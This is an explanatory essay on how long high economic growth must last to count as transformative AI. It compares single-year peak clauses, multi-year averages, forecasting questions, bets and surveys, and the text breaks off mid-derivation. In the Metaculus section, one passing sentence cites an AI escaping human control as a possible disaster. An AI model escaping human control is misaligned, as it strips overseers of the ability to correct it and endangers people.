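# How long must high growth last to count as transformative AI?

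## Why a growth test for transformative AI needs a time period

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No one can measure such a change directly, so forecasters often use economic growth, which statisticians already track, as a proxy. In a common version of this test, TAI has arrived when AI makes world output grow by 30% in a year, about ten times the present rate.

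A growth figure is incomplete without a minimum duration and a starting level. World output could rise by 30% in a year because machines had taken over most work, or because a quarter of the world's factories had reopened after a disaster shut them the year before.

### Output, growth and doubling time

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP with the effect of inflation removed (US Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Quick Guide*, 2020). If a country sells 100 loaves at $1 each one year and 102 loaves at $1.10 each the next, its revenue rises by 12% but its real GDP rises by only 2%. Gross world product (GWP), or "world output", is the total for all countries, always adjusted for inflation.

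The annual growth rate compares one year's output with the previous year's. Output that rises from 100 to 103 has grown by 3%, which is roughly the world's current rate. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

Statistics offices also publish growth by the quarter. In the United States this is usually published as an annualised rate, which is how much the economy would grow in a year if one quarter's growth continued for four quarters. In an example from BEA, US real GDP rose from $10,493.1 billion in the third quarter of 2003 to $10,597.1 billion in the fourth, a ratio of 1.0099, or 1.0% in the quarter. Raising that ratio to the fourth power gives 1.040, so the annualised rate is 4.0%. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* puts world growth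 at an annualised 3.9% in the last quarter of 2025, which means output rose by slightly less than 1% during those three months.

Annualising a quarter's growth makes it easy to compare with a year's, but it also magnifies short swings. A rise of 6.8% in one quarter is enough for an annualised rate of 30%. EconoFact's *Is there a single value of GDP growth* (2021) points out that US GDP grew at an annualised 33% in the third quarter of 2020 but was still 2.8% below its level a year earlier. BEA has since revised the 33% up to 35.3%. The US would therefore have passed a 30% test in the middle of a pandemic if the test used annualised quarterly figures.

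Doubling time is the number of years output takes to double at a steady growth rate. For a growth rate *g*, written as a decimal, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years, and at 30%, in 2.6 years. Tom Davidson calculates in his *Takeoff speeds report* that the doubling time of world output was 83 years in 1870 and 19 years in 2019.

### From the Industrial Revolution to a percentage

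The original definition of TAI included no numbers. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Karnofsky (2016) roughly defined TAI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He conceded that this left a great deal of room for judgment. He added a longer definition based on what AI systems could do, such as the tasks that make up most full-time jobs, but said that it was also far from precise.

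Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood its comparison to the industrial revolution, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had accustomed them to thinking of a much smaller change.

Specifying a growth rate leaves less room for misunderstanding. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, reasoned that the Industrial Revolution had raised world growth about tenfold, from 0.1% to 1% a year, and that a tenfold rise today would mean 20–30% a year. The passage is now a standard reference, and a user called nostramus quotes it at the start of a question on Metaculus, a website where people publish and score forecasts. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses "explosive growth" for anything above 30% a year. Some use a lower figure of 15%, including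 a forecasting tournament that asked about it in questions to AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* defends measuring output because GDP tends to move with military power, technological progress and civilisation's total productive capacity. Davidson also expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI or one of a few other breakthroughs, such as radical biotechnology. If growth accelerates and there is no other compelling cause, he thinks it reasonable to attribute the vast majority of the acceleration to AI.

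### A recovery that passes the test

Suppose that world output falls from 100 to 75 in a disaster and returns to 100 a year later. Growth in the recovery year is 25 divided by 75, or 33%. That would meet a test for transformative AI that only required world output to grow by at least 30% in a year, even though output is no higher than before the disaster and AI need not have played any part.

Recovery from a slump can more easily meet a growth threshold that has no time period, because reversing a percentage fall takes a larger percentage rise. After output falls by a fraction *d*, it has to grow by *d* / (1 − *d*) to return to its earlier level. The last column of the table gives the fall that growth at each threshold would exactly reverse.

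| Growth in one year | Doubling time at that rate | Fall that produces this growth if output recovers fully within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 2.9% |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 13.0% |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 16.7% |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 23.1% |

If world output fell by 23% and fully recovered the next year, it would grow by 30% in that year. Such a fall would be an extraordinary catastrophe, but growth of 30% would be extraordinary too, and someone who forecasts over a century has to allow for both. A recovery could meet a 15% threshold more easily, since the fall before it would only need to be 13%.

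The apparent boom disappears when growth is averaged correctly over the full two years. BEA computes average annual growth with a compound formula: divide the last level by the first, take the root for the number of years, and subtract one. The result is zero when output starts at 100 and returns to 100. The plain mean of −25% and +33% is about +4%, which would make a world economy that had not grown at all appear to be growing faster than today's.

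The result also depends on which of two common methods is used to compare years. Suppose output runs at a rate of 100 throughout the first year, drops to 75 for the first three quarters of the second, and returns to 100 from the fourth quarter onward. The second-year average is 81.25, so annual averages show growth of 23% in the third year. Comparing each fourth quarter with the previous year's fourth quarter shows no growth in the second or third year.

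### What a complete rule has to settle

Anyone who wants a growth test that other people can apply has five choices to make.

1. The rate of growth. The choice is less innocent than it looks. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of economists' projections, includes simulations by Korinek and Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth about tenfold, to 18% a year, while wages collapse by about 85%. Growth of 18% passes a 15% test. It fails a test set at 20% or 30% however long it lasts, in a world that most people would surely call transformed.

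2. The length of time. Growth might have to stay high for a year, for several years, or for as long as output takes to double. The same rate can give very different dates. In the data that Davidson used for his *Takeoff speeds report*, world growth last exceeded 5% in a single year in 2006, but the five-year average last exceeded 5% in 1974.

3. The baseline. A rule can compare output with the year just before or with the highest earlier year. Metaculus has carried questions of both types. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) estimate the chance of growth of at least 30% in any of the following 15 years, a wording that a recovery could satisfy. For Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), they have to name the year in which output first exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level.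 Wording of this second type is a peak clause. Under it the recovery from 75 to 100 counts for nothing, and output would have to jump from 75 to more than 130, a rise of over 73%, to pass in that same year.

4. The area. World output moves less than the output of any one fast-growing country. If an economy that makes up a quarter of the world grew by 30% and everyone else by 3%, world growth would be just under 10%, below all the usual thresholds. A test on a single country would therefore register a local boom much sooner, but it would also be open to local wars and slumps. Even the world figure involves a decision about how to add countries together: the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* includes a separate overview table in which market exchange rates set the weight of each country.

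5. The cause. A rule can count any growth above the threshold, or only growth that someone can trace to AI. Cotra's definition has the causal condition built in, since it is about software that causes the acceleration. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* takes a similar line in a footnote about a lower threshold of 5%, where he would exclude growth that comes from recovery after a disaster or war and count growth that comes mainly from technological progress at the frontier. The condition deals with the rebound directly. Its price is that somebody must now judge why the economy grew, and part of the attraction of a growth figure was that it spared people such judgments.

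A peak clause, a compound average over both years, or a requirement that AI be the cause would each exclude the recovery from 75 to 100. The rules have different side effects, so people who agree that the recovery should not count can still disagree about which rule to use.

### Four views and two kinds of error

One view is that a single year of growth is enough if output ends the year far enough above its earlier peak. Another is that growth must stay high for several years, either in each year or on average. A third is that output must double within a stated number of years, which is close to Cotra's remark that output would more than double within four years of TAI. A fourth is that the milestone should not require growth at all, because what AI can do, or has already done to the world, may matter long before it shows up in the national accounts.

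Any of these rules can produce a false positive, counting the milestone as reached when no AI-driven transformation has occurred. It can also miss a real transformation or date it too late. A longer period makes false positives less likely, because the fast growth of a recovery ends once output is back to normal, but it also lengthens the delay in recognizing a real transformation. Under a rule that needs five years of 30% growth, the world economy will be 3.7 times its starting size before anyone can say that TAI has arrived, compared with 1.3 times under a one-year rule.

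A peak clause can also delay when the test is met, if the AI boom begins in a slump. If output again falls from 100 to 75 and AI then drives growth of exactly 30% a year, output goes to 97.5, then 126.75, then about 165. Growth meets the threshold in the first year, but output is not 30% above its highest earlier level until the third. A rule based only on annual growth would have given the right answer two years sooner here, but the wrong answer in the case where output merely returned to 100.

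Waiting a few years for a more certain verdict may matter very little for settling a bet, but a great deal for somebody preparing for the dangers of advanced AI. Davidson warns in the *Takeoff speeds report* that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist.

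## The view that one year is enough if output passes its earlier peak

Davidson's 2021 definition of explosive growth sets a rate of 30% a year for the whole world but no duration, so a single year is enough to meet it. Davidson seems to use the term that way himself. When he discusses a statistical model by his then colleague David Roodman, he gives its prediction for the "first year of explosive growth", which has a median of 2043 and an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

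Davidson also calls a period of growth explosive when he expects it to end. If nobody can automate the work of human carers, the output of everything else could still grow extremely fast, and GDP with it, while care is a small part of the economy. Later, most spending would go on care, and growth would slow to the pace at which care improves.

Poorer countries can achieve catch-up growth by adopting technology that already exists elsewhere. China's GDP grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, and Davidson takes this as a sign that 30% a year, about three times as fast, may be possible. He expects catch-up to add only a small boost to growth for the world as a whole.

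His definition has no baseline either, so the recovery from 75 to 100 described earlier would count as a year of explosive growth. People who write forecasting questions and bets have mostly dealt with this by keeping the single year but requiring output to pass its earlier peak.

### The wording of the peak clauses

In August 2020 Metaculus opened its question on the year in which the world's real GDP will first "exceed 130% of its highest level from any previous year". Forecasters must compare levels of output instead of growth rates, and the comparison covers all previous years, so a slump never lowers the threshold, however long it lasts. Because the question is about the first such year, one qualifying year is enough, whatever happens afterwards. An entry in a 2022 essay contest, Metaculus' *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence*, explains the clause as a 30% annual increase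 "not counting a sudden recovery from a recession".

In the related Metaculus question *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, forecasters estimate that world real GDP will first be "25% higher than every previous year" 3.35 years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn intellectual tasks as well as a human. This threshold is much lower than Cotra's doubling within four years, which nostramus quotes in the background text. One year of 25% growth followed by three years of 3% growth would raise output by only 37%.

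Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022, estimated the chance that by 2100 world real GDP in some year would exceed "115% of the highest GDP reported in any full prior year". Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI, explains that a follow-up survey adopted this wording as its definition of transformative AI. The definition does not mention AI, so it would be met even if cheap fusion power were what raised world output to 16% above its previous peak.

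Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who thinks AI could greatly speed up growth, has written some of the most detailed rules. His *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* is a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. It pays out if world output in any year before 2035 exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. In Barnett's example, if the highest figure by the end of 2025 is $100 trillion, output in 2026 has to exceed $130 trillion. The figures must be adjusted for inflation and can come from the World Bank, the IMF, the United Nations or another highly credible institution. One source is enough, so in a close case the estimate showing the most growth would decide the market, unless Barnett excluded that source as unreliable, which he reserves the right to do.

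One user found the market preposterous because, by his figures, the largest annual rise in recent decades was 9%, from 2020 to 2021. Another replied that growth in 2021 was only about 2.6% when measured from the earlier peak.

Metaculus also lists Barnett as the author of its January 2020 question about the 15 years after human-level AI, but the question's title includes no baseline. People may not notice the difference, since the 2022 essay compares the forecasts for this question with those for the 130% question as if both were about the same event. Yet a baseline could matter a good deal in those 15 years. The essay lists a disaster caused by AI that escapes human control among the reasons growth might disappoint after AGI, and a rebound from such a disaster could bring high growth before output passes its earlier peak.

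By 2023 Barnett was betting money on peak clauses. The economist Bryan Caplan gives the terms of two bets in *Explosive Growth Bet*, one between Barnett and Ted Sanders and one between Barnett and Caplan himself. Barnett wins either bet if inflation-adjusted world output exceeds 130% of its "previous yearly peak value for any single year" by the start of 2043. He also wins the bet with Sanders if world primary energy consumption meets the same condition. Energy is measured in physical units, so this condition does not depend on an estimate of inflation.

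The newest clause, in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), covers only the US. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest quarter on record as of one year earlier. Otherwise, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win. Moll proposed a bet on 14 August and posted the peak clause a day later. The clause protects his side from losing because of a rebound like the one after Covid.

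A one-year requirement is easier to meet with quarterly figures than with annual averages. Suppose output per person is 100 in every quarter of one year, rises to 104, 108, 112 and 116 in the next, and then stays at 116. By the fourth quarter of the second year, output is 16% above its earlier peak, and MacAskill's side wins. The annual averages are 100, 110 and 116, so annual growth is 10% and then 5.5%. This boom would never satisfy a clause that compares full years, like the tournament's.

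### The formula and its effect after a slump

Let *Y*ₜ be output in year *t*, and let *M*ₜ be the highest output in any earlier year. The 30% clause then requires

*Y*ₜ ≥ 1.3 × *M*ₜ

(The Metaculus and Manifold questions use "exceed", which makes no practical difference.) *M*ₜ is never lower than the previous year's output, so any year that passes the test has also grown by at least 30% over the previous year. A year with at least 30% growth also passes if the previous year was the peak, as it is in most years. The clause therefore changes the result only when the economy is in a slump or coming out of one.

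If output has fallen from a peak *P* by a fraction *d*, it stands at (1 − *d*)*P* and has to reach 1.3*P*. Dividing the target by the starting level and subtracting one gives the growth needed to pass in a single year:

1.3 / (1 − *d*) − 1

For a fall of 25%, this gives the 73% mentioned earlier. The table shows the same calculation for other falls and the other two thresholds.

| Fall from the peak | Growth that only restores the peak | Growth needed for 115% of the peak | Growth needed for 125% | Growth needed for 130% |
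|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% | 21% | 32% | 37% |
| 10% | 11% | 28% | 39% | 44% |
| 25% | 33% | 53% | 67% | 73% |
| 50% | 100% | 130% | 150% | 160% |

One can also write the required ratio of new output to old as 1/(1 − *d*) multiplied by 1.3. Growth by a factor of 1/(1 − *d*) only returns the economy to its earlier peak, so it does not count toward the 30%. Output must then grow 30% beyond that peak, as it would have had to without the slump.

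### How likely forecasters think such a year is

The participants in the tournament were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The follow-up survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023. Both predate several years of rapid AI progress. FRI planned to repeat the tournament.

The table gives median answers from Hadshar, with the number of respondents in brackets. The tournament column covers only people who also took the survey. "Domain experts" are experts in the subject of the question.

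| Group | Tournament: a year above 115% of the peak by 2100 | Survey: the same event by 2100 | Survey: transformative AI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) | 3.8% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) | 16% (58) |
| Domain experts | 25% (5) | 5% (23) | 15% (23) |

The superforecasters' answer barely changed between the tournament and the survey. The experts' answer depends heavily on who is in the sample. It is 19% for all the experts who answered in the tournament and 10% in the larger survey group. A median of five domain experts is very weak evidence.

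The last two columns seem inconsistent. The survey defined transformative AI as a year above 115% of the earlier peak, so both columns are about the same event. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the figures for 2100 should be at least as high as those for 2070. In all three groups they are lower, and among domain experts they are only a third as high. Many respondents must have reacted to the words "transformative AI" and paid less attention to the definition underneath. A precise growth clause may therefore not be enough to make people forecast the same thing.

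In 2021 Davidson put about 30% on growth above 30% by 2100, while the superforecasters put about 3% on growth above 15%. He also discusses a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. That result has limited bearing on a single-year rule, because an economy that grew by 2% a year for 79 years and by 30% in one would average only 2.3%.

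More recent forecasts of the 130% clause disagree. A version of Barnett's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* with a 2043 deadline, the same as in his bet with Caplan, has stood at 45%. In Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, 37 forecasters gave Caplan an 84% chance, which leaves 16% for the growth. Both crowds are small and the figures may date from different months, but the gap is still very large for such a clearly defined event.

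The three real-money bets are all at four-to-one odds, so the side that expects fast growth breaks even at a probability of 20%. Barnett accepted those odds for growth of 30% by 2043, and MacAskill's side accepted them for 15% in the United States a decade sooner. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) would side with Moll, though it treats the disagreement as genuine.

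Caplan bets against Barnett because he expects bottlenecks in resources, distribution, technology and above all politics. He wonders how world output could "more than double in a year" when it takes a decade to get building permits. Barnett needs only 30% growth to win the bet, and Caplan's argument is weaker against 30% growth than against a doubling.

Davidson replies to the bottleneck objection that there would be huge incentives to remove the obstacles, and that a single country that did so would be enough. Under a single-year rule on world output, one country would be enough only after a delay. If the country produced a quarter of the world's output and everyone else grew by 3%, it would have to grow by 111% in one year to raise world growth to 30%. If it grew more slowly, it would first have to become a much larger part of the world economy.

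### The case for stopping at one year

The main argument for the one-year rule is that nothing else is known to produce such a year. According to the 2022 Metaculus essay, the world economy's fastest annual growth in the preceding 60 years was 6.6%. At 3% a year, output takes almost nine years to rise by 30%. A year that passes the test would bring all of that growth, starting from the highest level the world had ever reached. That would already be very strong evidence that something fundamental had changed, and four more years of the same growth would not add much.

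The rule also settles the question as soon as the year's statistics are out, which helps anyone who wants the milestone to trigger a decision, such as adopting new safety rules or changing how a charity spends its money.

The one-year test is also hard to dispute. Applying it only requires dividing one number from a published table by another. Nobody has to decide why the economy grew, or whether a single weak year breaks a run of strong ones. Moll and MacAskill disagree strongly about the future, yet they agreed on a test within about two days of the first proposal, partly because it left so little to argue about.

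Whether one year is enough depends on how growth behaves afterwards. In the models that Davidson finds most relevant, AI systems do the work of people, and part of what they produce pays for more AI systems, which produce still more. Growth then speeds up every year, so requiring more than one year above 30% would only delay the announcement. In the example of the human carers, the boom could end soon after the first year above 30%. Someone who requires only one year therefore either trusts the feedback loop to continue or considers a 30% rise transformative even if nothing follows it.

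### What a peak clause does not exclude

The clause sets no condition on later years. Output that rises from 100 to 131 satisfies it whether it then stays there or falls back to 100. The 2026 bet pays out as soon as a qualifying quarter appears in the statistics, and a collapse in the next quarter would not reverse the payment.

A rebound can also pass if it overshoots the old peak, which can happen because technology and population can keep growing during a slump while output does not. Take an economy that would normally grow by 3% a year. Its output peaks at 100, stays below that level for four years because of a war or a depression, and in the fifth year returns to where it would have been without the interruption. Output is then 116, so the fifth year passes a 115% clause. Passing a 130% clause takes a longer interruption, with a return to trend in the ninth year bringing output to 130.5.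 A peak clause excludes a recovery that only reaches the old peak, but in both of these cases it would count an economy that has only returned to its old trend.

Recovering that much in a single year would be extraordinary, and a 130% threshold gives far more protection than a 115% one. Someone who uses the lower threshold could compare output with the old trend instead of the old peak, but then people would have to agree on what the trend was, and the rule would be much less simple.

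Finally, a change in how output is measured could make it appear to pass its earlier peak. Suppose statisticians start counting services that people now get free, and this adds 20% to measured output. Unless they recalculate earlier years in the same way, which would raise the old peak too, the change will look like a boom. The tournament's phrase "highest GDP reported" leaves some room for this mistake, since it could refer to the figure an agency originally published for the peak year instead of the revised one.

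The terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* prevent several such problems. They specify a single BEA series. If growth over the peak is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for BEA's third estimate of that quarter, and revisions after settlement do not count. If BEA abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides. MacAskill added that only humans count as population. Without that condition, measured output per person could collapse during a boom if officials started counting AI systems as people.

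Barnett deals with the same risk by keeping a veto over the data. Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, goes further and gives up on official figures. That bet also needs only one year, by the end of 2044, but it is judged on world output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", so a change in accounting can't trigger it by accident. But someone has to judge what output really was, and Caplan, the other party to the bet, decides whether Karnofsky's claim is plausible.

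## The view that growth must stay high for several years

The Industrial Revolution changed the world because the faster growth lasted. Using Cotra's figures, one year of growth at 1% instead of 0.1% would have left people less than 1% richer. Over 70 years, 1% growth doubles output, while 0.1% growth adds about 7%. Anyone who defines transformative AI by comparison with the Industrial Revolution therefore has good reason to require several years of high growth, rather than just a high peak rate.

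A multi-year rule can require either high growth in each of several consecutive years or a high average over a fixed period. The forecasting questions below all use averages, which are easier to satisfy than they look.

### Definitions and questions that cover several years

According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that brings a sustained rise in productivity growth, to at least three to five times historical averages.

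The word "sustained" matters a great deal at these rates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts recent US growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital, at 0.97% a year. Three to five times that is roughly 3–5%. One year of such growth would raise output by only two to four percentage points more than a year at the present rate. Ten years would raise output from the same inputs by 34–63%, compared with 10% at the present rate. But the definition doesn't say how many years count as "sustained", so two economists who accept it could disagree for years about whether the economy has met it.

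The vagueness may be deliberate. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft of the agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) doubted that any single indicator would have a sharp boundary beyond which AI counts as transformative. They preferred to track many indicators at once, including computing power, wages, interest rates and workers' share of income. They mentioned growth of 30% a year as one proposal among several, without specifying how long it must last.

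It helps to look at total factor productivity (TFP) as well as output, because investment counts towards GDP as soon as somebody builds something, whether or not it later proves useful. RAND, a research organisation, warns that a temporary surge in investment can raise output per worker without any underlying innovation, which would be a misleading sign of long-run growth. TFP is less exposed to this problem because it allows for the extra capital. But statisticians can't observe TFP directly. They calculate it as the part of output growth that labour and capital don't explain, so errors in measuring either one affect it.

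Forecasting questions need exact periods, and the longest one here is ten years, in Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020). At 6% a year, output rises by 79% in a decade, compared with 34% at 3%. In June 2025, the median forecast from 36 forecasters was December 2052. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from 2037 to 2123, and they gave a 20% chance that the average would not exceed 6% before 2170. Because the average covers the previous ten years, a date of 2052 means that growth would probably have picked up in the 2040s.

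In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI*, forecasters estimate the world's real average annual growth five years after AGI arrives. In October 2024, the median of 25 forecasters was 9.3%, and the middle half ran from 3.4% to 20.4%. The title could refer to the average over the five years or to the rate in the fifth, and the two could differ widely if growth is accelerating. If growth went from 5% to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, it would average about 20% a year, half the rate in the fifth year.

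In *What will be the annualized real world GDP growth rate*, the Metaculus user nor chose the period from 2027 to 2030 for a set of questions named Threshold 2030. The possible answers range from below 1% to above 50%, so forecasters who expect explosive growth can say so. The average growth rate depends on whether the period is three years, from the output of 2027 to the output of 2030, or four, from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030. If growth is 30% in 2029 and 3% in the other years, the average is 11.3% over three years and 9.2% over four.

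### Why a short burst can satisfy an average

A compound average growth rate depends only on output at the start and end of the period, so nearly all the growth can happen in one or two years. Suppose output grows by 30% a year for three years and then not at all for seven. It ends at 1.3³, or 2.197, times its starting level. The tenth root of 2.197 is 1.082, so the ten-year average is 8.2%, well above 6%.

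| Growth over ten years | Ten-year average | Passes a 6% average? | Most consecutive years at 30% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in three years, 0% in seven | 8.2% | Yes | 3 |
| 30% in two years, 3% in eight | 7.9% | Yes | 2 |
| 30% in one year, 3% in nine | 5.4% | No | 1 |
| 6.5% in every year | 6.5% | Yes | 0 |
| Recovery from 70 to 100 in one year, then 3% in nine | 6.4% | Yes | 1 |

Two years of 30% growth are enough to raise the ten-year average above 6% if growth is at its ordinary 3% in the other eight. A single year of 30% falls just short, but a single year of 38% would be enough. If two years of 30% growth interrupt steady growth of 3%, the ten-year average passes 6% at the end of the second year and stays above it for another eight years, even though growth has returned to 3%.

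In the last row, a recovery meets the threshold even though growth is averaged over ten years. Output had fallen from 100 to 70 before the ten years began, so the average includes the whole rebound and none of the slump. Any fall of more than about 27% would have the same effect if output returned to its peak in the first year and then grew by 3% a year. A peak clause would exclude these recoveries.

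A rule about consecutive years has the opposite weakness, because a single year slightly below the threshold can break the run. Suppose the rule requires growth of at least 30% in each of three consecutive years, and growth is 30%, 45%, 28% and 50%. Output has multiplied by 3.6 in four years, an average of 38% a year, but the economy fails the test. One remedy is to combine a high average with a lower minimum for each year, such as an average of 30% over four years with no year below 20%. This economy would meet that rule, which would still exclude an economy whose high average came from a single year of enormous growth.

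### A survey about five-year averages

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked several groups to forecast the American economy. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast average annual GDP growth over the calendar years 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

Respondents first gave an overall forecast of annual growth, then separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. The table shows the median forecasts.

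| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even in the rapid-progress scenario, none of the medians is close to 15%, let alone 30%. The economists gave that scenario a probability of 14% on average. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that useful technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. For comparison, US growth averaged about 4.1% a year between 1951 and 1973.

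The economists' median forecast for TFP growth in 2045–2049 is 2.5% a year if AI progresses rapidly. That is 2.6 times the recent rate of 0.97%, a little short of the three to five times required by Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition of transformative AI. The typical economist in the survey therefore thinks AI could outperform people at most tasks without raising growth enough to meet that definition. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the distant future came mainly from different beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less from those about how fast AI would improve.

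However, these numbers are weak evidence about a short boom because the survey has no question about growth from 2030 to 2044. Suppose the US economy grows by 2.5% a year except in 2035, 2036 and 2037, when it grows by 30% a year. Both five-year averages would still be 2.5%, although the economy would end up about twice as large as without the boom. This gap matters because one economist in the survey expected AI's effect on the level of output to be mostly complete by 2050.

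A short boom inside either period would raise the average, but the average would be far below the boom's peak. Four years of 2.5% growth followed by 30% in 2029 would average 7.5%. Medians also obscure extreme forecasts. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full forecasts for 2045–2049, assuming rapid progress, and found a 10% chance of average growth above 8.4%. For the AI experts, the top tenth of the combined forecast reached 10%, the highest value the analysis allowed, and some had forecast growth well above that.

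The sample is also small and partly self-selected. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only two of the economists in the final sample came from the group of well-known economists they had hoped to recruit. They gave some economists' answers more weight to correct for experience and location, but this weighting cannot correct for differences of opinion between those who replied and those who did not.

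### How development economists look for lasting growth

Development economists have the most experience distinguishing lasting growth from short booms. In the usual picture of a rich country, growth follows a steady trend of about 2% a year, with modest ups and downs that last three to five years. *Institutions, growth accelerations and growth collapses* (2016) contrasts this with the many countries where growth has come in booms and busts. There, one good year is poor evidence of lasting growth.

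*Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) sets criteria for identifying lasting episodes of faster growth in GDP per person.

1. For each year *t*, take output per person in the eight years from *t* to *t* + 7 and fit a straight line to its logarithm. The slope of the line is the growth rate for the period. It must be at least 3.5% a year.

2. Do the same for the eight years that end in *t*. Growth after *t* must be at least two percentage points higher than growth before it.

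3. Check that output per person in year *t* + 7 is at least as high as in any year up to and including *t*.

4. If several neighbouring years pass, choose as the starting date the one at which a change in the trend fits the data best.

Indonesia in 1967 easily passed the first two conditions. Its output per person had been shrinking by 0.8% a year and then grew by 5.5% a year. A country that was already growing fast and continued to would fail the second condition. So would one whose growth rose very gradually, for instance by a tenth of a percentage point a year, however rich it eventually became.

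The third condition is meant to exclude recoveries. Suppose a war reduces output per person from 100 to 70, after which it grows by 4% a year. That is fast enough for the first condition and a large improvement on the war years. But after seven years output is only 92, still below its prewar peak, so the episode fails the third condition. At 6% a year, output would reach 105 and the episode would pass, even though nearly all the growth was recovery. The condition is weaker than the peak clauses in forecasting questions and bets, which require output to exceed the old peak by 15% or more. Hausmann and colleagues note that five of the twelve accelerations they found in Europe began in the 1950s, when the region was recovering from the Second World War.

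An economy can also pass the filter without eight good years, because a straight line fitted to logarithms gives a jump in the middle of the period more influence than one at either end. If output per person is flat for years, rises by 21% between the fourth and fifth years of the period, and is then flat again, the fitted growth rate is 3.6%, and the economy meets all the conditions with one year of growth. The ten-year average has the same weakness, but it matters more here because a 21% jump in one year is much less extraordinary for a small country than for the world.

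Hausmann and colleagues applied the filter to 110 countries and found 83 accelerations in 60 of them, all beginning between 1957 and 1992. The typical country had about a 25% chance of starting one in a given decade. Growth rose by 4.7 percentage points on average, which left output almost 40% higher at the end of the episode than it would have been otherwise.

For 69 of the accelerations, growth could also be measured over roughly the next ten years. It stayed at 2% or more in 37 cases, was between zero and 2% in 16, and was negative in another 16. Nearly half of these accelerations had therefore faded, even though all of them had met an eight-year test. Ecuador's output per person, for example, grew by 8.4% a year after 1970 and later shrank. Accelerations that followed external shocks, such as a change in a country's terms of trade, tended to fade, while those that followed economic reform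 were more likely to last.

This is the best historical evidence for requiring high growth to persist. If nearly half of all eight-year accelerations fade, one strong year shouldn't be treated as a permanent change, but eight strong years don't prove permanence either. Nor does the evidence show that a boom has to be permanent to matter. A country that becomes 40% richer and then grows slowly has still become much richer, and a world whose output doubled before growth returned to normal might well count as transformed.

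These countries are only loosely comparable to a world with AI. Most were poorer than countries at the technological frontier, so they could grow faster for a time by catching up. Some of the Middle Eastern accelerations probably came from oil booms. These two common sources of temporary growth are largely unavailable to the world as a whole, which has no richer economy to catch up with and no outside buyers for its oil. However, no country in the data has grown by 30% a year for eight years, so the data cannot show how such growth would end.

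### How many years it takes to distinguish growth from noise

Economic growth varies from year to year for many ordinary reasons. Let *s* be the standard deviation of yearly growth, which measures how far a typical year lies from the long-run mean. If yearly growth rates are independent, their average over *n* years has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*, because good and bad years partly cancel out.

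Now suppose that mean growth rises by *D* percentage points. A common rule of thumb is to take a change seriously when it is at least two standard deviations, which chance alone would produce in the upward direction only about 2% of the time. Applied to the average, this gives

*D* ≥ 2*s*/√*n*

and therefore

*n* ≥ (2*s*/*D*)²

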